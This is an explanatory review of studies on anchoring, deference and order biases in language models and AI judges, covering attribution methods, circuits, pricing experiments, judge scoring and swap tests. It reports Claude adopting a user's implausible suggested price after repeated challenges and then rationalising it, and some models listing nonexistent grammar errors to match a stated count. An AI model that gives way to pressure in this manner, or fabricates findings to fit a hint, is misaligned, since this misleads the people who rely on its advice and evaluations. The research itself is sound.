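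The later study by Owusu and colleagues, which replaced the number with X's in the control prompt, found a less consistent difference between high and low anchors. High anchors shifted the expected answer more in three of the four models. In the fourth, the instruction-tuned Llama model, low anchors shifted it by 6.3% of the range between the options and high anchors by only 2.3%. The stronger effect of high anchors may therefore depend on the question format and the choice of control.

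### Tracing the effect to parts of the prompt

The experiments so far show that a number changes the answer, but not how. One way to find out is to remove parts of the prompt and record how the model's probabilities change. *Anchors in the Machine* applies this method to six models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, using questions based on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Each prompt consists of a scene, a comparison question, an estimation question and an anchor.

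The anchor is one of four parts that can each be present or absent, giving 16 combinations. For each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, the method subtracts the answer's log-probability without the anchor from its log-probability with the anchor, in each of the eight combinations of the other three parts. The average of these eight differences is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure first developed to analyze voting power. A positive value means that adding the anchor makes that answer more likely on average.

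Higher anchors usually raised the models' expected answers, but the Banzhaf values did not reliably rise with them. In GPT-Neo-125M, the expected answer often rose after the high anchor while the anchor's average Banzhaf value fell.

This mismatch can arise because the analysis averages the Banzhaf values over all 101 answers, which measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely rather than whether it favors percentages near itself. If an anchor of 65 doubled the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, the anchor's average Banzhaf value would rise but the expected answer would not change. If it made answers near 65 more likely and all the others much less likely, the average could fall while the expected answer moved toward 65.

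Some of the shortened prompts are also unnatural. Removing the anchor can leave a prompt that begins with an incomplete sentence like "The roulette wheel landed on." A model's response to such a sentence may be weak evidence of how it uses a number in a complete one. *Anchors in the Machine* acknowledges that the method measures the influence of parts of the input and doesn't reveal the computation inside the model.

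### Restoring activations inside a model

Huang and colleagues studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method called activation patching. The model's 32 layers process the prompt one after another. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the information at each token. The intermediate results are called activations.

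Activation patching uses three runs. In the first, the model reads the normal prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question, which changes the answer. The third run repeats the second but restores the saved activation at one token and layer. If the answer probabilities move back toward those of the normal run, that activation carried information the model used.

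Huang and colleagues applied this to ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. In six of them, the model first said whether the quantity was higher or lower than the anchor. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the final estimate, but only through activations before the middle layers, and their effect wasn't clearly larger than that of the question's subject. The model's own answer to the comparison had almost no effect. In the other four questions, an irrelevant number influenced the estimate somewhat, but less than the question's subject did.

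They conclude that anchoring is "shallow", meaning that it happens mainly in the early layers, but the evidence is limited. Attention copies information from one token to later ones, so restoring the activation at the anchor's own position may stop helping once the information has moved, even though later layers could still be using the number at other positions. The method also shows only that a token matters to the answer, as any useful clue would, not that it pulls the answer toward a particular value.

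Huang and colleagues also compare their results with a theory of human anchoring called selective accessibility. On this theory, considering whether a quantity might equal the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and those facts shape the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman instead proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. We can't tell from the patching results which explanation better fits language models, because the results don't show which facts the model retrieved or whether it adjusted at all.

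DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its written reasoning on questions where it showed little anchoring. Huang and colleagues suggest that other information had diluted the anchor's influence, but a difficult question could also lead a model both to discuss the anchor more and to rely on it more. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring. When prompted to restate every number before answering, the models showed slightly less anchoring on all five test questions, though the overall change was not statistically significant. Mentioning an anchor therefore doesn't seem to increase its influence by itself.

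### Finding the pathways that carry the number

Owusu and colleagues looked for the connections that carry the anchor's influence. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 of the slot-machine questions in multiple-choice form.

They measured the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the correct option and the option that matched the anchor. A smaller difference means the anchor's option has become more likely relative to the correct one. The slot machine lowered the difference in every model, by an average of 0.12 to 7.10 depending on the model. A drop of 0.12 reduces the odds of the correct option against the anchor's option by about 11%, while a drop of 7.10 divides them by about 1,200.

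They then treated each model as a network of attention and feed-forward components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). They estimated how much each node or edge contributed to the drop and selected those with the highest scores, which together are called a circuit.

To test a circuit, the researchers ran the control prompt and kept the circuit's activations, but replaced all the others with activations from the slot-machine prompt. If the circuit carries the anchor's influence, the model should behave almost as if it had not been given the number. A score of 1 means this behavior is fully recovered, and 0 means none of it is. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method scored 0.92 to 0.97 when it selected edges and 0.60 to 0.71 when it selected whole nodes.

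Owusu and colleagues take this as evidence that anchoring runs through pathways rather than a few biased components. But edges generally do better than nodes in such tests, whatever the behavior, because they are smaller units, so a circuit made of edges can leave out more of what is irrelevant.

The models process low and high anchors with much of the same circuitry. About two-thirds of the top 5% of edges for one kind of anchor also appeared in the top 5% for the other. A circuit selected with either kind recovered almost as much of the other kind's effect as a circuit selected specifically for it, while random sets of edges recovered far less. Each model therefore seems to have a common route for such numbers, whether they push the answer up or down.

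The route lies mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues found their shallow effect in one of the same Llama models, so the two studies agree on that model, but the Qwen results show that anchoring isn't shallow in general.

Further training also changes which edges matter most. In the Qwen base model, its own top 5% of edges recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors, while the edges ranked in the top 5% for the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Disabling certain edges to block anchoring might therefore stop working after the developer trains the model further.

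None of these experiments compared how the model processes irrelevant and informative numbers. If it uses the same connections for both, blocking those connections to reduce anchoring would also make the model worse at using evidence. Researchers could test this by presenting the same number once as a slot-machine result and once as a reliable measurement, then comparing the circuits the model uses in each case.

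All the models in the studies of model internals have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The multiple-choice format also affects the results. The instruction-tuned Qwen model showed anchoring in both directions on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options. The circuits may therefore differ when a model writes its own number. They may also differ in the strongest current models, whose answers to factual questions barely change when they are given arbitrary numbers.

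### Anchoring and deference to a user

A model may also adopt a number because a user seems to want it to. This is deference, whereas anchoring requires only that a number be present. Nobody expects an answer to match a number from a slot machine, so deference can't explain a shift toward that number. When a user says "my manager thinks the price should be $78", the model might use the number as evidence, anchor on it, defer to the manager, or do some combination of these.

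*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026) varied the source of a suggested price and when the model received it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini recommended a price for a premium T-shirt, given its cost ($12), the desired profit margin and the price ranges of competing products. Without a suggestion, their average prices were $63.71 and $56.97, respectively.

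In one condition, the suggestion came before the model's answer and was attributed to one of seven sources, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. The table shows the average shift across all seven sources. The implied weight is this shift divided by the distance from the model's unaided average to the suggestion.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Shift, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Implied weight | Shift, GPT-5.4 Mini | Implied weight |
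|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | 0.02 | −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | 0.13 | −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 0.46 | −$4.51 | 0.45 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 0.45 | +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 0.15 | +$17.76 | 0.54 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | 0.05 | +$12.74 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | under 0.01 | +$5.55 | under 0.01 |

Both models sensibly gave less weight to prices that were harder to justify. Claude also generally adjusted its price more when the suggestion came from a more credible source. A suggestion of $52 lowered its average price by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey. This may be reasonable rather than deferential, because a source that makes smaller errors deserves more weight.

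GPT's response to a suggestion of $58, its usual price, doesn't fit a weighted average of the suggestion and its unaided average price, which would fall between $56.97 and $58. Its average price rose from $56.97 without the suggestion to $60.52 with it. The rise was largest when the suggestion came from an intern. Perhaps the model took a low-status source as a sign that the price was too low, but the experiment didn't test this.

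Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried less complete product descriptions. The formula predicts that a model with less information should follow suggestions more. Claude more often copied the suggested price exactly, but the average shifts did not change consistently in either model. This is a weak test, because the unaided prices varied about as much as they did with the fuller descriptions, so the models may not have become much less certain.

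### When the suggestion comes after the answer

In the other main condition, the model first gave its own price. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the suggestion and its source. If the model didn't adopt the suggested price, the user repeated it up to four more times in increasingly assertive terms.

When Claude saw a suggestion of $78 before answering, it recommended exactly $78 in 14.8% of cases. After a single challenge, it did so in 97.5%. With a suggestion of $100, the share rose from 0.1% to 63.6%.

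Anchoring alone doesn't explain this well. Claude's own price was already in its context and should also have acted as an anchor, keeping the second answer closer to the first. When the suggested price was higher, Claude either copied it or stayed near its original price, whereas averaging the two would usually have produced an answer somewhere in between.

A challenge could carry some information, since a user who doubts an answer may have a reason, but repeating the challenge adds no more. The share of conversations in which Claude adopted $160, a price far above the product's intended range, still rose from 12.6% after one challenge to 83.4% after up to five. This is the study's clearest evidence of deference. Claude never adopted $1,000, and it adopted $10, which is below cost, in only 13% of conversations.

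GPT was more resistant. It never adopted $160, and it adopted $90 in 10.7% of conversations after up to five challenges. It copied $70 exactly 7.0% of the time when the suggestion came first and 32.1% of the time after one challenge. But when the suggestion came first, 85.2% of its answers were already within $2 of $70, so much of the increase may come from answers that moved from near $70 to exactly $70.

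Cohen and Hage-Youssef write that simply asking "Are you sure?" can change a recommendation, but every challenge in their experiment also included a price. They would need to test challenges without a price to separate the effect of the user's doubt from the effect of the number. They also tried Gemini 3 Flash with suggestions made before the answer, but left it out of the main analysis because its responses were unreliable and varied little with the price or its source. The results cover two models and one product, and other models may respond differently.

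The explanations for the prices did not reveal the deference. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 and called it a competitive price for a premium basic. After the user mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, Claude changed its price to $160 and argued that the cotton, certification and guarantee made the shirt a luxury product. The original description had included all of these details.

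## Do earlier scores and stated counts change an AI judge's grade?

An earlier score or a stated count often changes an AI judge's grade, sometimes by enough to reverse a decision. In the largest experiment, seven of eight judges gave the same texts lower scores when the prompt included a low score from a supposed earlier round. Part of that drop may be a response to the information that the work had already failed, rather than anchoring on the number. Earlier judgments can also make a grade more accurate when they carry real information.

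### Low scores from an earlier round

In many systems, an AI judge scores an answer, and any answer below a pass mark is revised and scored again. The first score may still be in the prompt when the judge gives the second. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first score affects the second.

They used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote one "competent but not exceptional" answer to each. Eight models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions:

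- The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- The revision prompt added a label saying that the answer was a revision.
- The prior-score prompt added the label, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

The answers never changed, so the random score was an irrelevant anchor, but the prompt presented it as a real earlier evaluation. Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. This produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the baseline.

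| Judge | Average shift in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
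| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. The acceptance rate depends on both how far the scores shift and how many lie near the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell less than a third as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell more.

Larger model size did not reliably reduce the effect of the earlier score. The two largest shifts were in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and within the Llama family only the smallest model shifted much. The type of task made more difference. The average drop was 0.05 points for code review, against 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types. Ease of objective checking probably doesn't explain code review's smaller drop, because factual answers are also checkable and had the largest drop.

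Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could exaggerate a downward shift. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and task with a baseline average from 3.0 up to 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, by 0.23 points on average across all 60. The study's main weakness is that it used only one answer for each of 20 tasks. The thousands of repetitions give precise averages for these texts but provide little evidence about others, and Claude's wide interval reflects this.

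### A pull toward the number or a reaction to failure?

Every prior score in the experiment was below the pass mark, so a judge could give lower grades either because it moved toward the number or because it ignored the number and marked down work that had failed before. Comparing the prior-score prompt with the revision prompt doesn't separate these explanations, because the prior-score prompt also includes an attempt number, and a fourth attempt suggests three earlier failures whatever the score.

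Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's token probabilities on one creative-writing task. The average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. With a prior score, the probability that the new score began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to almost 0, and the probability that it began with a 4 rose from 0.07 to almost 1. These probabilities were practically the same for all four prior scores. They call this a "threshold-like" response, in which the presence of the metadata matters much more than the value of the prior score.

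The first digit is too coarse to establish this. If nearly every score from GPT-4.1 began with a 4 and the average was 4.36, the judge must have been giving decimal scores, and these could have risen with the prior score. For example, a judge that gave the prior score a weight of 0.25 and its own score of 5 a weight of 0.75 would answer 4.00, 4.25, 4.50 and 4.73 after the four prior scores. All of these begin with a 4, and their average is 4.37, almost the same as GPT-4.1's.

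In a second GPT-4.1 test, on a summary, the judge's average score fell from 4.25 at baseline to 3.82 when it saw a prior score. Its score was 0.27 higher for each extra point in the prior score. A weighted average of the baseline and the prior score, with a weight of 0.27 on the prior score, gives 3.77, so this result looks much like ordinary anchoring. But when the prompt told the judge to disregard the metadata, the value of the prior score no longer affected the grade, while the overall drop remained. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from the number and some from the rest of the message.

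People also mark work down after a rejection that comes without a number. In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, assessed 19 machine-learning papers. About half saw a note on the first page saying that a leading conference had rejected the paper. This group scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the other reviewers did (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). Stelmakh and colleagues consider several explanations, including anchoring, deference to the earlier reviewers, and a bad first impression that leads people to notice evidence confirming it.

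Statements that contain no score can also affect some AI reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) measured how a disclosure statement affected papers that AI reviewers had previously accepted. Compared with reviewing the papers again without it, the statement raised Sonnet's rejection rate by 18 percentage points and Argon's by 16. When these models wrote a review before giving a rating, the increases fell to 10 and 8 points. Haiku, Flash and Pro showed no significant rating penalty.

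The same experiment included Jev, the decision model from the sentencing test. The statement increased the share of its accepted papers that it rejected by 13 percentage points when the decision used its most likely rating, and by 77 points when it used the expected rating. The most likely rating usually stayed the same. The expected rating fell by only 0.44 points on average, but this changed many decisions because many accepted papers were just above the boundary. So although finer scores avoid ties, they make a judge's decisions more sensitive to small shifts.

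A better test of the two explanations would include prior scores above the judge's own. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar experiment with people, in which Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) showed grant reviewers invented scores attributed to other reviewers. The invented scores were randomly higher or lower than the reviewer's own, and 47% of reviewers changed their scores, almost always toward the ones they saw. A reaction to failure can't explain the upward changes, but a wish to agree with colleagues could explain changes in both directions. For AI judges, the experiment would also need a control prompt with the same fields but an unrelated number in place of the prior score.

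### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, using 441 samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had classified each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier AI classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had been right on 219 samples and wrong on 222. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to classify the samples again.

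On the 222 items the first classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the correct label 21.6% of the time at baseline and 23.0% with only a revision label. When the prompt included the first classifier's wrong label, the rate fell to 11.3%. GPT-4.1 then gave that same wrong label 81.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% when the prompt didn't include it.

For the 219 cases that the first classifier got right, the researchers chose one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier result. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and agreement with the supplied label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, so nearly all the additional errors matched that label. In this experiment, the judge moved toward the particular answer in its prompt. A general suspicion that something had gone wrong would not produce this pattern.

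Whether that is a mistake depends on how accurate the earlier labels usually are. At baseline, GPT-4.1 correctly labeled 48 samples in the first group and 167 in the second, or 49% of all samples. The first classifier was right on 50%, so its labels deserved some weight. The experiment supplied only wrong labels, so it measures the harm from following them but not the benefit from following correct ones.

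However, the two classifiers often made the same mistakes even when GPT-4.1 couldn't see the earlier label, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges. Showing GPT-4.1 the label also roughly halved the number of errors it corrected, which gives a company that runs a second check to catch the first one's errors a good reason to hide the first result.

### Stated error counts

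Stating how much there is to find can also influence a judge. To test this, Yang (2026) introduced ErrorBench in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*. The benchmark has 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors according to a human annotator. Six models listed the errors they found and gave a total.

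In the blind condition, the prompt asked whether the text had any errors. In other conditions, it said that the text contained "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was the true count, two more or two fewer.

The table also shows two measures of quality before and after the prompt supplied the true count. Count-F1 compares only the reported and true counts, and equals twice the smaller count divided by the sum of the two. If a passage has four errors, a model that reports six gets 8/10, or 0.8, and a model that reports four gets 1.0 even if none of them are real errors. The location score checks whether the reported errors overlap with those the annotator marked, and it penalizes false alarms more heavily than missed errors.

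| Model | Shift in reported errors, low to high count | Anchoring index | Count-F1, blind → true count | Location score, blind → true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.94 | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.99 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.90 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.99 | 0.28 → 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.27 → 0.25 |
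| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.34 |

The GPT and Claude models reported almost exactly as many errors as the prompt stated. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a misleading improvement. When the prompt gave no count, it reported about seven errors too many per passage. Stating the true count raised its Count-F1 from 0.58 to 0.99 but hardly changed its location score.

The location scores depend on matching short descriptions to the text, which is imprecise. Yang therefore had the models write corrected versions of 83 passages and compared the edits with those of two annotators. Supplying the true count raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average and the edit score by only 0.04.

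A model can list nonexistent errors to reach a stated count. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one in the blind condition, the word "theirselves". When the prompt said there were six, it listed that error and five that did not exist, four of them supposed spaces before punctuation marks. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 in the blind condition and two when the prompt said there were two.

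All six models had a higher location score when the prompt understated the number of errors than when it gave the true number. A model limited to listing two errors probably lists the ones it is most confident about, and fewer false alarms raise the location score. This would be a bad trade-off in a safety review, where a missed problem may do much more harm than a false alarm.

Yang points out that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions. A user who says a text contains exactly six errors is asserting a fact, so "find and list all of them" amounts to a request for six. The small shifts in the Gemini models are not proof that they resist anchoring, because these models reported too few errors whatever the prompt said.

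Under either explanation, if an evaluation gives the expected count in the prompt and then rewards the model for matching it, the score partly measures the effect of the hint. Yang cites a 2024 competition on correcting clinical notes, in which the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline said that each note had one error or none. That was a legitimate part of the task, but a similar hint could inflate the results of a document review or code audit.

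### Earlier ratings of the same work

The scores a judge has just written can also influence its next ones. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Some of that gap may be because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which left little variation to correlate with coherence.

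Stureborg and colleagues also changed the order of the ratings. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings agreed best with the experts' when coherence was rated first. The rank correlation fell from 0.400 in first place to 0.368 in fourth, a small drop, but in the direction expected from anchoring.

Scoring each quality in a separate call removes the earlier scores from the judge's context. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters* with 12 AI judges and 2,377 student essays. Separate calls halved the "halo", the correlation between a judge's sub-scores beyond what the essays themselves explain. The remaining half can't come from seeing earlier sub-scores, so it probably reflects a general impression of the essay. Trained human raters also show a halo, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the AI judges had a larger one.

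Grades that build up over a conversation may be more vulnerable to anchoring, because the judge repeatedly revises its own earlier assessment. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a typed exam for a small university course on AI. One AI agent interviewed the student. A second, hidden agent tracked which criteria the student had met, told the interviewer what to ask next, and updated its ratings after every message. Students earned full credit only for points they raised without detailed prompting.

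The hidden agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, gave the top grade to 20 of 40 exam attempts. Claude Fable 5 then graded the finished transcripts without seeing the earlier ratings, and gave the top grade to only two. To check whether the difference came from the model, Challen and Zilles had GPT-5.2 grade the transcripts too. The two fresh sets of grades matched each other 65% of the time, but each matched the original grades only about a third of the time. The leniency therefore came mostly from the grading method, not the model.

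One possible explanation is that the agent gives generous ratings more readily than it withdraws them. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly marking a criterion as met after each message and never withdraws a mark, the chance of a wrong mark reaches 30% after seven messages, the median in these exams. A fresh reading gives it only one opportunity to make the mistake.

Challen and Zilles found a different problem when they tested the system on a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing. The hidden agent let terms from the model answer slip into its guidance, the interviewer passed them on to the student, and the agent then gave the student full credit. The student got the top grade, though the rules allowed at most the second-highest. A fresh reading of the transcript resulted in the third-highest.

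The audit doesn't show how much of the leniency came from the stored ratings, because the hidden agent was also running the interview. Grading the same transcripts one message at a time, with and without the earlier ratings, would separate the two effects. It is also unclear which grades were right. Challen and Zilles each regraded ten transcripts and agreed on six. One was more lenient than both fresh AI readings, while the other, who had written the grading rules, was stricter.

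### When an earlier judgment helps

People who grade exams often look at scored samples first to learn what each mark means. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) treats the lack of this step as a limitation of simple AI graders, and describes a system that stores earlier decisions to keep its grading consistent. AI judges need this kind of calibration because they differ greatly in strictness. In Sunkavalli's study, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

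Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether showing a judge one scored example improves its grading. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for judges, each with one good answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call, and its judgment on a question counted as correct only if the good answer scored higher than the other three. Some prompts also included an answer to a different question and the score GPT-5.4 had given it earlier.

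| Scored example in the prompt | Accuracy, one call per answer | Accuracy, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The examples helped slightly when the judge scored each answer once. The largest gain was 2.1 percentage points, about the same as the margin of error on each figure. The gain disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer, which suggests that the examples mainly reduced random variation. Averaging reduced that variation much more, but cost about five times as much.

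This test could easily miss an anchoring effect. If an example lowered the scores of all four answers by a point, the ranking and the accuracy would stay the same. The result is relevant to choosing the best answer, but it doesn't show that an example is harmless when a judge compares each score with a fixed pass mark.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed that a single example of a 4-point answer changed a judge's scores for unrelated answers from a financial assistant. This led them to run the experiments in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, where the prompt contained a reference answer to the same question as the answer being graded, labeled with a score from 1 to 5. When the label was 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B gave scores closer to it.

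A reference with full marks changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset, but brought them closer to human ratings than the other references did. A large change in scores therefore doesn't necessarily make them less accurate. Li and colleagues recommend using a full-mark reference, though its advantage may not come from the stated score of 5. A good answer to the same question also helps a judge see what is missing from a weaker one. The full-mark references came with the datasets, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the others, so the two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the score.

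Several examples may work better than one because they show more of the scale. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) compared six prompts for scoring essays from 0 to 4. All six produced too many 2s. The prompt that combined scored examples with guidance on what counts as evidence for each score came closest to the distribution of human scores, and it did especially well on essays that deserved a 0 or a 4.

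An earlier judgment of the same work can help too, if it is accurate. *PaperScorer* (2026) gave Claude Code the output of a separate model trained to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. Over 500 papers, this raised the accuracy of Claude's accept-or-reject decisions from 63.0% to 70.6%. But 70% of the papers had been rejected, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 70%. The prediction corrected Claude's tendency to accept too many papers, but the accuracy gain alone is weak evidence that Claude became better at telling good papers from bad ones.

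## Does the order of answers or rubric options change an AI judge's choice?

The order of two answers often decides which one an AI judge picks, especially when they are close in quality. Some models favor the first answer and others the second. When a judge scores one answer at a time, the order of the options in the scoring guide also shifts the score. Judging each pair in both orders usually restores the judge's ranking, but it makes the differences between answers look smaller than they are.

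### Early swap tests

In a swap test, a judge compares the same two answers in both orders. If it picks the answer shown first both times, each answer wins once.

In an early test of answer order, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions.

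ChatGPT had a much stronger bias in the opposite direction. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Anyone running the evaluation could have made either model look better by choosing which answer came first. Both judges had instructions not to let the order affect their verdicts.

An AI judge that seems to favor the first answer may instead favor its label, because many prompts call that answer "Assistant A". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using pairs of very similar answers made by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question. Claude-v1 gave consistent verdicts on only 23.8% of the pairs and favored the first answer on 75.0%. When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was mostly toward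 the second answer. Much of its apparent position bias was evidently a preference for the name "Assistant A".

Renaming made little difference to GPT-4, which was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs before and 66.2% after. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the way models process text from left to right, but they did not test either explanation.

### Figures for newer models

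Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, ran the swap test on three newer models. Each judge read a news article and two summaries of it, then answered with a single letter, A for the first summary, B for the second or C for a tie. They set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation. The table covers only the pairs on which the verdict depended on the order, and it leaves out any that the judge called a tie.

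| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First summary chosen both times | Second summary chosen both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The last column presumably covers pairs with a winner in one order and a tie in the other. The main experiments in *BayesJudge* used 1,000 pairs. If these counts come from the same sample, swapping the order changed the verdict on about 91% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 33% for GPT-4o-mini and 14% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

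The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest a small preference for the second summary, although Zhang and colleagues describe the model as effectively unaffected by position because their estimate of its bias is close to zero. If the model had no preference and the pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur about once in 200 times.

The prompt always called the second summary "Assistant B", so the test can't distinguish a preference for the second position from a preference for the letter B. The judges also had to answer without writing any reasoning, and all three are small or inexpensive models. The strongest current models, or the same models when allowed to reason, may behave differently. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is also sensitive to order outside news summaries. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on a collection of chatbot conversations,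 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five whose verdicts changed most often when the answers were swapped.

The same model can favor the first answer in one test and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but it mostly favored the second summary in Zhang and colleagues' test. In the same 2026 paper, GPT-4.1-mini favored the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. So a correction estimated with one prompt and one kind of text may make the bias worse with another.

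### Why close comparisons are more vulnerable

A simple model of paired comparisons shows why position matters more when two answers are close:

P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(quality gap + order effect)

The quality gap is the first answer's quality minus the second's, as assessed by the judge. The order effect is positive if the judge favors the first position and negative if it favors the second. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the sum of the quality gap and the order effect into the probability that the judge picks the first answer, which is 50% when the sum is 0.

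Suppose the better answer leads by 0.4 and the order effect is −1.2. When the better answer comes first, the sum is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, and it wins 31% of the time. When it comes second, the quality gap is −0.4 and the sum is −1.6, so the first answer wins 17% of the time and the better one wins 83%. Moving the better answer from first to second raises its chance of winning by 52 percentage points.

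If the better answer leads by 3 instead, it wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 99% when it comes second. The order effect is the same size as before, but it changes the chance of winning by only 13 percentage points because the difference in quality outweighs it.

An order effect of −1.2 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues fit a model of the same form that also allows for ties, and their estimates correspond to order effects of about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If two summaries were equally good and the judge didn't declare a tie, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the first one about 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 45%.

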